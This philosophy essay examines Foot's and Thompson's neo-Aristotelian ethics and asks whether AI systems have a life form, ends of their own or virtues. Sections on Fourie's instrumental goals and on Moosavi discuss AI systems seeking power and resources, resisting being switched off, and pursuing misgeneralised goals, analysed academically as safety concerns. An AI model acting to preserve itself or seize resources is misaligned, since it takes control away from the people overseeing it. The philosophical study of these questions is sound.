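McDowell's account of where reasons come from relies on what he calls second nature. A child first does fair and brave things because adults insist on it, then comes to enjoy doing them, and eventually can say what is good about them. By then it is second nature to her to see a friend's trouble as a reason to help. Schuringa (2022), in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, explains that McDowell calls this process natural because human beings ordinarily grow up this way. McDowell opposes "bald naturalism", which counts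 as natural only what the natural sciences study. Someone with a second nature can criticise her outlook, but only from inside it and a piece at a time, like a sailor repairing a ship at sea.

This answers the wolf's question but seriously weakens Foot's position, because the human life form now explains why people need an upbringing but not which upbringing is right. Thompson, whom Schuringa quotes, complains that McDowell's second natures are basically cultures, or parts of them. A boy trained by the SS from childhood might find its reasons as obvious as the farm boy found his. McDowell can say that the SS boy's upbringing was objectively bad, but he has to make that judgment from within his own upbringing.

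Criticism from inside a practice doesn't show that the practice is more than a convention. Hendley mentions a play in Super Bowl XLIII in which a player ran most of the length of the field out of bounds to catch an opponent who had intercepted the ball. Many fans complained that the rules allowed this. Such criticism can improve the rules, but football remains a game that people might have played differently or not at all. Hendley argues that McDowell needs something like Foot's account of human needs if he wants to say that ethical reasons are real.

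### Knowing the human form from within

McDowell's objection treats human nature as something people learn about from outside, as a zoologist learns about wolves. Thompson denies that people learn everything about their own life form this way. He borrows Anscombe's idea that people can know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. A man who gets up from the kitchen table to take a camera upstairs knows what he is doing before he takes a step, although anyone watching could only guess. He may still be wrong, for example if the house has no second floor. People also know that they are hungry or in pain without having to watch themselves.

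Thompson then argues that hunger, pain and intentional action cannot appear in an individual whose life form does not include them, any more than someone who has never learned to calculate could do long division. So the man with the camera can work out that human beings act intentionally by reflecting on what he is doing, whereas a scientist from another planet would need to observe people to learn this.

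Ethical knowledge might work like this too. Someone who knows that a promise is a reason to act would then know, from within, something about how human practical reason works when it works well. Grasping the standard would be part of living a human life, so the standard would not come from outside reason, as McDowell feared. Thompson claims only to have made room for this possibility, and the caution is justified. The camera example shows that human beings have the power to act intentionally, but a torturer has that power too, and the example doesn't show which uses of it are good.

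Thompson also admits that people can judge which practical thoughts are characteristically human only by relying on their own sense of what counts as a reason. This makes the appeal to human nature seem redundant. If you have to decide that justice is worth having before you can say that it belongs to the human form, then saying so adds no support for that decision.

Thompson's distinction between two levels of the theory makes the worry more precise. The formal level is just the claim that standards for practical reason are life-form standards, while the substantive level is the list of what a particular life form requires. Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias*, thinks that justice is a convention that cripples the strong. He could accept the formal claim and add that the just man is the deformed one, stunted like a bonsai, and the formal claim doesn't settle whether he is right.

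Foot's defenders can reply that an explanation may be true even if nobody uses it to make decisions. People knew that water puts out fires long before they knew what water was made of. Hlobil and Nieswandt also think that facts about human needs can teach something to people with a decent upbringing. In the 1950s, many British hospitals kept parents away from sick children for most of the week, and research into the harm this did helped end the practice. The doctors already cared about children but had not understood what children needed. Callicles is a harder case because he disagrees about what to care about.

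Observation also guards against wishful thinking. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, discusses what Millgram calls the Pollyanna problem, the danger that philosophers will leave the ugly parts out of their account of human nature. This danger grows as a theorist relies more on knowledge from within.

### Custom, disagreement and change

People who learn about the human form through their upbringing can easily mistake local custom for human nature. Aristotle, for example, thought some people were slaves by nature. In *Changing Our Nature*, Congdon (2023) quotes Bernard Williams, who pointed out how much Aristotle's list of virtues differs from any we would draw up now. Williams doubted that human nature could timelessly demand one particular kind of life.

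Schuringa replies that practical wisdom stays the same even though ethical outlooks vary. On his reading of Aristotle, practical wisdom unites the virtues, so a culture can offer a rival outlook but not a rival to practical wisdom. His main example comes from Jonathan Lear's work on the Crow, a people of the North American plains whose idea of courage centred on war and hunting buffalo. When the buffalo disappeared and the Crow had to live on a reservation, the old ways of being brave no longer made sense, and they had to find new ones. Some of them plausibly did this wisely, but recognising which responses were wise and which were mere surrender already requires a view about what is worth preserving.

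Hacker-Wright looks for more definite content in what he calls an "invariant core". He argues that people cannot help thinking of themselves as agents who act for reasons, and that nobody becomes such an agent without a minimally decent upbringing. Children need to learn prudence, and to feel that they are competent and that their aims are worthwhile. They learn this only from adults who are patient with them, take risks for them and restrain their own desires, so human beings need some courage and temperance.

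Congdon objects that readers find this convincing because of their own upbringing, which was shaped by history. That may be so, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, since infants need years of care in every culture we know of. The argument's weakness is that it proves so little, since parents could be brave and patient with their own children and still be cruel to everyone else's.

Variation within a population raises a further problem. Ruffs, a kind of wading bird, have three types of male. Most defend a patch of ground where females come to mate, others display alongside them, and a few look like females and mate by stealth. Ornithologists do not consider the stealthy males defective. Perhaps human beings vary in the same way, with some keeping promises and others breaking them when it benefits them. Andreou, whom Hendley quotes, says the reasonable default is that "being a mixed moral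 type is naturally sound", so a person could be only partly virtuous without being defective.

Foot would answer that promise-breakers rely on a practice that would collapse if everyone behaved as they do. But the stealthy ruff also relies on other males to attract the females. To explain why only the promise-breaker is defective, she has to add that he ignores a reason, but we were supposed to learn what the reasons are from the natural history.

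Human nature may also change. Woodcock points out that every trait now considered good in a species began in a mutant unlike the rest. The first of our ancestors with an unusual capacity for sympathy would have been defective by the standards of the time. Neo-Aristotelians can avoid this result by revising their description of the life form, but Woodcock thinks they are then inventing the norms they claim to find. His example is an early emu with small wings, which is defective if we describe it as a flying bird but well made if we describe it as a flightless one. This objection seems hasty for emus, since whether they live by flying or running is a fact about them, even if the answer was unclear for a long time. It is more troubling for humans, because our values affect how we describe human life.

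Congdon accepts that the human life form changes and argues that it can still support objective judgments. A judgment about an owl's eyes concerns owls as they are now, and it doesn't become subjective because owls evolved. Foot said something similar about promising, which would matter less if people could bind one another's wills with a mind-control device. People can't do this, and no individual chose that limit, so it constrains what anyone can reasonably think about promises.

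According to Congdon, people also change their life form by finding words for it. For example, women who suffered sexual harassment had grounds for complaint before the term existed, but having the term changed what they felt, what they expected from others and how they could live. By contrast, naming the microbiome did not change the microbes in the human gut. Congdon offers this account as an alternative to two familiar views of moral progress: that people finally notice a timeless moral fact, or that there was no fact to notice.

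The proposal leaves one hard case, in which a regime has, over many generations, bred and trained people to feel no humiliation at being servants. Congdon says that some wrongs would not exist if human beings were so different that humiliation had no place in their lives. Congdon could say that servitude still stops these people from flourishing, but if their needs have changed along with their feelings, it is difficult to say what they are missing.

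### How much content is left

The formal claim survives all these objections because it has so little content. Callicles, the farm boy and a historicist like Congdon can all accept it. A theory that took its norms directly from survival and reproduction would have much more content, but some of those norms would be monstrous, and neither Foot nor Thompson holds such a theory. McDowell's second nature has as much content as a good upbringing can give it, but that content does not come from the species.

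Foot's argument from human needs falls somewhere in between, and it is strongest for virtues that almost any human life would go badly without. It makes a good case for looking after children, keeping one's word, and having some courage and self-control. It gives much less guidance on how far justice extends to strangers, or how much of a life someone may spend on art or on making money, and in these matters people have to rely on judgments they bring to the study of human nature. Even its firmest conclusions depend on particular facts about humans, for example that children are helpless for years and that adults cannot control one another's minds. We would need a separate argument for a being that was never a child and whose makers can rewrite its dispositions.

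## The view that the reasons of non-human rational beings are unknown to us

Thompson's example of a rational being that isn't human is an intelligent Martian, and *Apprehending Human Form* compares its reasons to its eyesight. An animal that cannot tell red from green does not necessarily see badly, because some sighted species need to make that distinction and others don't. The umbrella jelly needs no sight at all. So nobody could say what good eyesight would be in a Martian, if it has eyes, without knowing how Martians live. Thompson thinks we know just as little about what would count as a reason for a Martian to do something, and writes that "the mind goes blank" at the question.

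These Martians make objective judgments and think in concepts, as people do, but their practical life might have a quite different structure in which justice plays no part. Callicles thought the just man was deformed. Anscombe, Foot and Hursthouse all deny this about human beings, but Thompson suggests they should admit that Callicles might be exactly right about Martians, and so "confess to immoralism about the Martians".

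In a note to *Natural Goodness*, Foot too imagines rational beings on another planet, who cannot think calmly about their own futures. It might be rational for them to pair up, with each partner making all decisions about the other's future. Foot would call the same choice irrational in a human adult, because it would give up too much independence. In notebooks she kept in 2006, she imagined Martians who become nervous when they think about the distant future. She thought they could avoid such thoughts altogether without any fault in their reasoning, unlike the young smoker she had discussed with Voorhoeve.

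Foot knows what reasons her Martians have because she invented their way of life. With real Martians, we would have to find out. Thompson allows that a person with a telescope might discover that Martians think and act intentionally, but it would be harder to learn which of their reasons were good. We judge human reasons by relying on our own sense of what counts as a reason, but we couldn't judge Martian reasons that way. If most Martians kept their word and some broke it whenever they benefited from doing so, a human observer would struggle to tell whether the second group was defective or a healthy variant, like the ruffs that mate by stealth.

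### What carries over to other rational beings

Only the formal level of the theory, the claim that practical standards are life-form standards, applies to Martians as well as to us. Thompson regards this claim as logical analysis that a radically alien thinker could accept unchanged. The substantive level describes something that writer and reader share because both are human. Thompson (2004), in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, adds that Foot could have made the same formal claim while holding that prudence was the only human virtue. Foot's case for justice is separate from the formal claim and depends on what human beings are like.

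In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson sketches several possible rational species. In a Humean species, appetite would supply the goals and reasoning would only find the means. Members of a Hobbesian species would also recognise reasons of prudence, but none of justice. In a Calliclean species, Callicles would be right about justice. Thompson sees no incoherence in the Humean species and is less sure about the other two. Foot can grant that such species are possible and then ask, "But is it so with us?" Her evidence that it isn't is that people ordinarily call choices reasonable or unreasonable, and advise against them, without closely studying the chooser's goals.

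All rational species must share one kind of reasoning. According to Thompson, a being doesn't reason about what to do unless it sometimes does one thing because it thinks this will help to bring about, or is part of, another thing it is doing or wants to do. So we can know some of the reasons non-human rational beings have. A Martian who wants to cross a river has a reason to look for a boat, but whether he has a reason to return a boat he borrowed depends on what Martians are like.

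Humeans and Kantians think they know more than this about every possible reasoner. Humeans think that practical reasoning, in any species, can only be finding means to ends. *Changing Our Nature* explains that Kant moves the grounds of ethics into the structure of pure practical reason, which is not specific to human beings. *What is it to Wrong Someone?* reads Kant as holding that anyone who meets aliens that can reason about means and ends must suppose that the moral law is already present in them, and that if they show no sign of it, something is impeding its development.

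Thompson thinks both positions claim too much about forms of life in general. His own position is not subjectivism, since a Martian could still be quite wrong about what Martians have reason to do. Deligiorgi (2019) observes in *Moral Natural Norms* that Kantian and neo-Aristotelian ethics are both objectivist, so they disagree about how widely an objective standard applies.

This modesty about other species creates a problem for Thompson's defence of human justice. He says that the human habit of treating "that would be unjust" as a reason is part of what makes our species the kind it is, and so part of what makes the thought true. He compares this to what Kant called the "fact of reason", and he accepts that our confidence in justice must at a certain level be "groundless". But if a Hobbesian species is possible, its members could defend their indifference to justice in the same way, and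 anyone who relies on this defence of human justice could not consistently object.

### An AI with a life form of its own

Thompson writes about Martians and doesn't apply this view to machines. On his account, an AI could be a rational being with its own life form only if it were alive, because he treats thought as an activity of living things. If an AI were such a being, it could reason well or badly about its ends, but nobody could work out which by consulting a list of human virtues. If it broke a promise whenever that was useful, its makers could not conclude from this whether its practical reason was malfunctioning or working properly. Breaking promises might be as serious a defect in this AI as it is in a person, or it might matter as little as whether a tree's leaves rustle. The makers could still complain that the AI was bad for people, since that is a judgment of secondary goodness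 and doesn't require knowing the AI's life form.

It would also be unclear whether such an AI could owe anybody anything. *What is it to Wrong Someone?* is about duties that one person has to another, such as a borrower's duty to a lender, where a particular person can complain if the duty is not met. Thompson argues that such a duty can exist only if both sides fall under a single order of justice, and that two separate but identical orders are not enough. He imagines two peoples on opposite sides of the Alps, the Lombards and the Schlombards, whose systems of contract law are identical by accident. A Lombard and a Schlombard meet in the mountains, perform what each takes to be the proper ritual and go home believing they have a contract. Thompson says they have no contract, because each is thinking of an obligation under his own people's law and no law covers them both.

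If the shared human life form is what makes justice between strangers possible, a human being and a Martian owe each other no justice when they first meet. Thompson knows that many readers will find this intolerable, since killing a friendly Martian seems to wrong the Martian. He suggests that other virtues might protect it, but concedes that perhaps no defence is completely satisfying. A rule against killing any reasonable creature would protect the Martian, but only in the way that environmental law protects rare birds, which have no standing to complain of a broken duty. An AI with its own life form would also neither owe us justice nor be owed it at the start, although shared practices might later bind it and us together. Kindness could still give people reasons not to mistreat it, and it might have reasons of its own not to harm people.

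### History or make-up

So far the Martians have been obviously different from us. The theory's implications are harder to work out for a being that closely resembles a human, because we first need to know what makes something a member of a life form. Membership might depend on the being's make-up, meaning how it is built and what it can do, or on its history.

Thompson thinks living things share a life form because of their history. He imagines twin humans, who live on a planet that developed independently of Earth but came to be like it in every respect. Their anatomy textbooks contain the same sentences and diagrams as ours, but he holds that theirs describe twin humans while ours describe humans. He argues that if being human simply meant having this anatomy, our textbooks would be true by definition, but anatomists had to discover what is in them. As far as we understand nature, living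 things share a life form by belonging to a single line of descent that passes on traits, and no such line connects the two planets. Twin humans may need exactly the virtues we need, but their need comes from their own life form.

Technicians can keep human cells multiplying in a vat for years. *The Representation of Life* describes a case in which cells just like these appear by accident in a South American lake with the same chemistry as the vat, and go on dividing there. Thompson says that the lake would eventually contain a new species of one-celled creature. Cell division in the lake would then be the reproduction of a species, while cell division in the vat would not, although no laboratory test could tell the two cells apart. The example makes it hard to believe that physical make-up alone determines what a living thing is doing. It is weaker evidence that ancestry makes the difference,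 since the lake cells also live differently, as whole organisms.

Donald Davidson's Swampman has the right make-up but no history. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes the 1987 passage, in which lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. His body is reduced to its elements and the tree, by coincidence, turns into his physical replica. The replica moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell the difference. Davidson says it cannot recognise his friends, because it has never come to know anything, and he doesn't see how it could mean anything by the sounds it makes.

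Thompson's swamp duplicate, which he thinks is not even alive, falls outside every standard of natural goodness. It could seem to keep its word for years without being just, or seem to cheat everyone it met without being defective. He thinks that even twenty years would not connect it with any particular life form.

A recent challenge to Thompson extends the Swampman case to a whole universe. A god creates a perfect copy of the universe as it was in 335 BC, including a replica of Aristotle who goes on to teach and argue as the original did. The replica remembers a father who never existed, and nobody around him has ancestors. If sharing a life form requires a line of descent, he has no virtues or vices, whereas the Aristotle of Twin Earth, who does have ancestors, can have both. The god's role slightly weakens the example, because Thompson allows that if a creator peopled several planets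 from one idea, all the inhabitants might share a life form. But the difficulty remains if the second universe comes about by accident.

This challenge relies on Foot's own belief that natural goodness is systematically connected with benefit. Suppose some deer become trapped in a dense thicket of thorns. They have enough food but no room to run, and no predator can reach them, so the slow ones raise their young as successfully as the fast ones. Foot said that a slow deer is defective even in a zoo, and she would presumably say the same here. Later, a new predator kills all the deer in the surrounding forest. Centuries after that, naturalists find the thicket deer and describe a species that survives by hiding, so slowness no longer counts as a defect. An early thicket deer and a later one could have the same genes and lead exactly the same life. Yet only the early one would be defective,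 because of deer outside the thicket that had no effect on it.

The proposed remedy makes the standard depend on the individual's own constitution and the surroundings that actually affect it. Two deer alike in both respects must then be equally sound, and the replica Aristotle, in his replica Greece, must have all the virtues of the original.

Foot came close to this problem in a notebook entry of May 2006. She imagined a Martian who, unlike her other, nervous Martians, was born with a human calmness about the future. He would apparently do better if he thought ahead, gave up smoking and lived longer. But if that is better for him, his reasons seem to depend on what he is like rather than on what Martians are like. She found no clear solution. On Thompson's account he is a defective Martian, which is hard to accept if his defect is that he looks after his health.

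The example of the thicket deer gives us good reason not to let remote events decide whether an animal is sound. Still, an individual's constitution cannot be the whole standard, because a blind owl's constitution includes its blindness. To call the owl defective, we have to compare it with something else. Defenders of the remedy compare it with a way of living that would reliably bring an owl food and offspring in that habitat. This works well enough for owls, but for rational beings it brings back the problem with standards drawn from survival and reproduction, since a talented swindler may have very reliable ways of getting what he needs.

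Suppose that engineers build an AI to resemble a human mind, perhaps by reproducing the structure of somebody's brain in software. If descent decides the matter, the AI is not human, however exact the copy. Any life form it has is its own, and its virtues might match ours only in the way a twin human's would. But Thompson separates twin humans from us because their resemblance to us is an accident, whereas this AI, unlike Swampman, resembles a person because engineers copied one. He mentions two natural ways of passing on forms of this sort, reproduction and habituation into a practice, and copying a brain is not obviously either. Training a model on human writing is more like habituation, which would at most bring the model into human practices without making it a human being.

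If an AI's reasons depend on its constitution and surroundings, it has human reasons to the extent that it has human needs. A faithful copy in a body that could go hungry and fall ill would have much the same reasons as we do to be prudent and to keep faith with others. A copy that never tired, and that its owners could restore from a backup, would share fewer of them. A program that merely writes as people do would resemble us in its output, which is poor evidence of its needs. On this answer, investigators can at least examine the AI itself and its circumstances. On Thompson's answer, they would first have to identify the AI's kind, and there may be no agreed way to do that for a new sort of machine.

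### Pointless cruelty

It is much harder to accept that Martians might have no reason to stop torturing a puppy than that they might have no reason to keep promises. The puppy's pain seems to be a reason to stop, even if the torturer is from Mars. The comparison with eyesight doesn't help Thompson here. Good eyesight varies between species because sight serves the animal that has it, but the reason not to torture the puppy seems to come from the puppy, which suffers just as much whoever is hurting it. An objector can therefore agree with Thompson about promises, and even about prudence, and still insist that any reasoner, including an AI, has missed something if it knows what pain is and sees nothing against causing it for no purpose.

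Relativists deny that the Martian has missed anything. Russell Blackford discusses one such argument, by the philosopher Shaun Nichols, in an article for IEET, a technology think tank. Nichols imagines intelligent, rational and well-informed Martians who do not believe that torturing puppies is wrong. They lack the emotions that lead us to revile it. Nichols argues that we have no independent basis for calling our emotions right and theirs wrong, so our condemnation is justified only relative to creatures with emotions like ours. These Martians may appall us without making any intellectual mistake.

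Nichols makes the standard relative to a creature's emotions. A neo-Aristotelian could reply similarly by making it relative to the creature's life form, which leaves more room to criticize the creature. A Martian who feels nothing for the puppy could still be defective by Martian standards, if Martian life requires kindness to animals. Whatever the Martian has reason to do, a human being who sees the puppy suffering has a human reason to step in. Thompson also doubts that intuitions about science-fiction cases count for much, because such cases are hard to think about. By contrast, he thinks the twentieth century established that every human being who thought it a good idea to kill another for "beautiful purposes" was wrong.

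These replies make relativism easier to accept, but they don't show that the objector is mistaken. When Humeans said that the cool calculating man had made no error, Foot answered that the man failed to recognise a reason. The objector says the same about the Martian. Foot could reject this only by insisting that all reasons depend on the agent's life form, which is what the objector disputes.

She might compromise by arguing that any rational species living in groups would have to discourage pointless cruelty. That is plausible, but it would explain only why its members should not torture one another. To explain why they should not torture the puppy either, neo-Aristotelians would have to accept at least one substantive reason that holds for every reasoner, and so concede part of what Kant claimed. If they refuse, they have to allow that a Martian or an AI could know exactly what the puppy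 was feeling, go on hurting it for no reason, and still be reasoning perfectly well for a being of its kind.

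## The view that an AI has no life form and so no ends of its own

An AI could reason well for a being of its kind only if it belonged to a kind the way owls and human beings do. Many Aristotelians deny that it does. They class AIs with beds and saws, whose purposes all come from the people who make and use them. If they are right, there is no point in asking what an AI's virtues might be.

### Beds, coats and doctors

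In the *Physics*, Aristotle distinguishes things that exist by nature from products of art. An animal or a plant has within itself a source of its own movement, growth and rest. A bed or a coat has no such source in so far as it is a bed or a coat. A bed left in the rain rots because it is wood. Human beings come from human beings, but beds do not come from beds. Aristotle uses an example from Antiphon to show this. If someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, what came up would be wood and not another bed.

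Machines that change themselves seem to be an exception. Aristotle considers a similar case, a doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is in the patient, but only because he happens to be a doctor. Aristotle thinks some artefacts can cause changes in themselves in this incidental way. An AI that rewrites its own code might be one of them.

Later in the same book, however, Aristotle says that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, it would produce ships by nature, and that the best illustration of nature is a doctor who treats himself. An AI that could design and train its own successors would be rather like wood with the art of shipbuilding in it, so his remarks about beds do not settle whether it is an artefact. Anyone who calls it one has to add that its skill still serves ends that people gave it.

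### Imposed ends and the means they require

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) allows that AI systems have rich internal dynamics and may modify themselves, but holds that they do so within ends that people impose through design, training and deployment. He calls them complex artefacts because people build them in layers. Chips are the material for computing infrastructure, which is the material for a trained model, which is the material for a commercial service. People can impose a different end at each layer, and these ends may conflict.

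Fourie discusses instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else. AI safety researchers worry that resources, power and staying switched on would help with almost any final goal, so a capable system might pursue them whatever people built it to do. Fourie explains this using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, without assuming that the machine develops a will of its own. Nothing about iron makes it turn into a saw, but Aristotle says a saw has to be iron if it is to cut. In the same way, a bed has to be stable and roughly level if anyone is to sleep on it.

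What is necessary for an AI depends on the end imposed on it, how far ahead it plans and its surroundings. If training rewards long-range planning and the system then has to work where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources, even though no designer listed that as a goal. Fourie contrasts this with behaviour that arises by accident, as when a man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, an unusual request and a quirk of the infrastructure can coincide and produce behaviour that looks purposeful, though nobody aimed at it.

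If Fourie is right, power-seeking is no evidence that a system has ends of its own. Aristotle finds hypothetical necessity, meaning what is required if an end is to be achieved, in living things as well as in saws, so we can't use it to determine where an end came from. But "necessity" is often too strong a word for an AI's power-seeking. Aristotle's saw cannot cut unless it is made of iron, whereas an AI can usually book a flight without seeking power.

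The explanation also doesn't show how a task's need for resources leads an AI to acquire them. A saw needs iron, but a smith has to see that need and fetch the iron. When an AI acquires the resources its task requires, no engineer fetches them. Either training has built in the habit or the system has worked out the means itself, and Thompson thinks working out means to ends is the one kind of reasoning that all rational beings share. Fourie says that words like "pursue" are only functional descriptions here, which leaves open whether the system reasons.

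He concludes that makers should manage instrumental goals and not expect to remove them like bugs. They could, for example, shorten how far ahead a system plans, so that it has less need to gather resources or preserve itself. This is sensible advice, but it shows that he overstates the contrast. If the necessity comes from an end that people imposed, they can sometimes remove the necessity by imposing a different end.

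### Who benefits when a machine works well

An end that somebody else gave you can still be your own, as when parents shape what their children want. John Basl and Ronald Sandler use this example to argue against the idea that artefacts have only borrowed ends. They add that a broken leg is bad for a sheep whether or not anybody cares, even though people breed sheep for human purposes. Basl accepts that artefacts have interests, though he thinks these never matter morally. He bases an organism's ends on what natural selection favoured in its ancestors, and training might give a network functions in a similar way.

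Moosavi replies, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, that anyone who says a thing has a function already assumes that someone or something benefits when the thing performs it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function, because only the pumping does the animal any good. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but its function is to carry people because they find that useful, so the benefit goes to something outside the car. A dog's survival is an end for the dog whether or not anyone else gains from it, and Moosavi concludes that the dog has a good of its own and the car does not.

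This argument does not depend on who made the car. If a car popped into existence in a world without people, it would have all its usual powers, but it would not be supposed to start in any sense. A Merino sheep is different, even though people bred it for its wool. Producing wool for textiles is an end it has because of us, but its heart and legs would go on serving the sheep if we all disappeared.

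Moosavi's examples are cars and knives, but her question of whether any part of a thing works for that thing's benefit also applies to an AI. A chess program's search for good moves serves whoever wants to win or to be entertained. A system that resists being switched off is a harder case. It may resist because it cannot finish its task once it is off, as Fourie's account would suggest, and then its resistance still serves our end. If no person gains from its staying on, its resistance might be a side effect, like a car's noise, or it might benefit the machine.

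Her argument cannot decide between these, because it starts from the functions we already recognise. She admits that it shows what people are already committed to and cannot independently establish which things have interests. This limitation matters little for cars, since hardly anyone thinks a car has a good of its own, but it matters for AI because people disagree about it. The argument also requires an account of functions that refers to value, while many philosophers of biology want to explain functions by causes alone.

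### Practical wisdom and virtue

Other Aristotelians argue from what an AI cannot do. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons deny that any AI could have practical wisdom, the virtue of deliberating well about how to live. They grant for the sake of argument that engineers might train a system to behave as decently as a nice teenager, whose good habits are enough in familiar situations. But a wise adult also knows when to break a rule. In one of their examples, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, then gets a chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life, playing too far away for him to get back that night. The teenager insists that a promise is a promise, while at least some adults would forgive the person for going.

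Groff and Symons argue that no rule fixes how much a particular promise weighs against a particular wish, so engineers have no rule to program. They don't think training would help either. Engineers could train a system on examples of respect for persons and fairness, but the system would then seem to need further examples to show it when to apply each principle, and perhaps others to show it how to apply those.

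The regress is less worrying than it looks, since people also learn from cases how to weigh promises against concerts, without separate lessons for each level. Groff and Symons would answer that people acquire a rational power, which can't be described in terms of regular sequences. This is a metaphysical claim, and they accept that a Kantian or a utilitarian will not find their argument conclusive.

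They also assume that a machine-learning system can do only what is probable given its training examples. This is much too strong as a general claim about machine learning. The chatbots they discuss, DeepMind's Sparrow and OpenAI's ChatGPT, date from 2022, and AI systems have since found proofs that weren't in any training examples. However, a computer can check whether a proof is correct, and there is no similar check for the promise about the geraniums.

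Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, reaches a similar conclusion by way of Thomas Aquinas. He first defines a virtue thinly, as a stable and reliable disposition that perfects one of an agent's powers. A text-correction program that learned to recognise irregular verbs missing from its dictionary might qualify. In the full sense, however, moral virtues involve the emotions, which Tabaczek thinks machines lack, and prudence requires at least an intuitive grasp of human nature and its ends. He also holds that intellect and will depend on an immaterial soul, so nobody could build them out of matter. He would accept the term "artificial" prudence for a medical system that makes good judgments about a patient's treatment.

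Readers who don't believe in immaterial souls will want another reason. Tabaczek offers one when he classifies an AI's goal-directedness as "teleonomy", biologists' term for behaviour directed by a program. But the biologist Ernst Mayr, whose definition he uses, applied the term to organisms, and wrote that an individual acting on its genetic code is no more and no less purposive than a suitably programmed computer. Tabaczek calls this remark useful for AI studies, but it counts against using teleonomy to separate machines from animals.

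Even if these arguments succeed, they do not show that an AI has no ends. Teenagers also lack practical wisdom, yet they have ends of their own and can reason badly about them. An argument that an AI cannot even reason badly would have to show that it does not reason at all.

### Thought as a phenomenon of life

Thompson's theory contains a premise strong enough to support this view. Replying to a person who doubts that he bears any life form, Thompson writes, "Thought and speech are phenomena of life if anything is." The doubter is thinking, and Thompson holds that describing something as thinking already presupposes a life form, just as describing it as eating or breathing does. Without the life form there would be only "a pile of electrochemical connections". He compares a life form to a language. The same sounds can mean different things in different languages, and they mean nothing apart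 from any language. Likewise, a physical process amounts to thinking only in a creature whose kind thinks.

Thompson does not discuss AI here, but his premise leads to a dilemma about it:

1. Only something that bears a life form can think or reason.
2. An AI either bears a life form or does not.
3. If it does, that life form sets the standard for its reasoning, and we don't know what the standard is.
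4. If it does not, it does not think or reason in the full sense, so it cannot reason well or badly.

Thompson infers from the fact that he is thinking that he has a life form. Somebody impressed by an AI could argue in the same way that it must have one too. People who class an AI with beds and saws will say instead that it has no life form and so does not reason, but they need a separate reason to deny it a life form.

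The fact that humans made an AI is not enough to show that it has no life form, since humans also bred Merino sheep, which have one. Thompson does not tie life to any particular chemistry either. He treats "life form" as something like a logical concept, akin to "object" or "relation", and finds the idea of life under different laws of physics intelligible. In a note he says he is not sure that a life form must have more than one bearer, though he knows of no way for nature to produce one without reproduction. Tabaczek also leaves some room, since he grants that one could call an angel virtuous, and an angel presumably does not eat or reproduce. The best separate reason for denying that an AI has a life form is probably Moosavi's, that nothing in a machine seems to work for the machine's own good.

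### Proofs and long tasks

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many people will say that whatever can do this must be thinking. If they are right and the systems are not alive, Thompson's premise is false.

His comparison with long division, which nobody can do without a method of calculation, helps them less than it first seems to. One correct answer would not show that a man had such a method, but if he went on to divide hundreds of new numbers correctly, we would conclude that he did. A system that proves one open theorem after another has at least as good a claim to having a method.

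Thompson, however, already denies thought in a harder case, that of the duplicate that lightning makes in a swamp, which would talk exactly as a philosopher does. He can therefore deny thought to a theorem-prover too, and no performance could refute the premise. He can still agree that the theorem-prover's proofs are correct, because a proof's validity does not depend on what produced it. A pocket calculator likewise gets its sums right, although nobody supposes that it understands numbers.

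This defence is consistent, but it makes the premise harder to believe. The swamp duplicate talks sensibly only by an enormous coincidence, which is one reason people hesitate to credit it with thoughts. An AI's training, by contrast, helps explain why it succeeds at proofs and would probably succeed again on similar problems.

Long tasks are a harder case for Thompson than proofs are. Suppose an AI agent spends a day looking for a fault in a large program. It runs a test to find out which part is failing, drops its first hypothesis when that part passes, and eventually writes a repair. To predict its next step, we have to know what it is trying to find out. Thompson's own mark of practical reasoning was doing one thing because it will help with another, and the agent appears to do this all day. He can still deny that these steps are reasoning, on the ground that no life form makes them so.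 But then "thinking in the full sense" is only a way of classifying the agent, not a description of what it can do, so the fact that a capable machine doesn't think in this sense is no reason to feel safer around it.

### Whose fault a bad goal is

If an AI has no life form, its goals are neither rational nor irrational for it. A human being whose only final goal was making paperclips would be defective, but a machine with the same goal would not be, because it has no life form by which to judge it defective. It might even be an excellent paperclip machine, in the secondary sense in which a house can be good, while doing great harm to everyone near it.

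On this view, we can criticize only people. We can call the engineers reckless for giving a powerful system such a goal, or call a user malicious for turning it against a rival. These are ordinary judgments about human wills, and Foot's theory applies to them unchanged, as it does to judgments about someone who fires a nuclear missile. The engineers also cannot excuse themselves by saying that the machine made a bad choice.

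The view is harder to apply to goals that nobody imposed. Fourie describes goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which a trained system competently pursues something other than what its training rewarded. If nobody wanted the new goal and nobody benefits from it, it is hard to see how the goal could be an end at all on Moosavi's account, unless it is the machine's own. It would be more like a car's exhaust, which the car produces even though that is not its purpose. But a system might find ways round obstacles to reach an unwanted goal, and a car does nothing like that to produce exhaust.

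An AI's makers may still be to blame for carelessness, as a builder may be when his wall falls on someone. But Fourie holds that nobody can anticipate every way such complex systems will interact with their surroundings. If a system did great harm even though its makers had taken every reasonable care, people could regret the harm and switch the system off, but on this view neither the machine nor any person would have reasoned badly.

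## The view that designers and training supply the AI's form of life

A harmful machine reasons badly if it has a form of life by which its goal is a defect. AI companies now write long documents about what sort of thing they want a model to be, and train their models to match. Perhaps this gives a model a form of life, much as evolution gave one to owls. A model with a bad goal could then be defective, whatever we think of the people who built it.

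### Good and bad of a kind

Foot separated the goodness of an oak from the goodness of a house, because a house is good only for the people in it. Crane and Sandler (2017), in *Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness*, think this separation hides how much the two judgments have in common. On their account, we judge watches, rabbits and people in the same four steps:

1. X is a K.
2. Ks are supposed to be F.
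3. X is, or is not, F.
4. So X is a good, or a deficient, K with respect to F.

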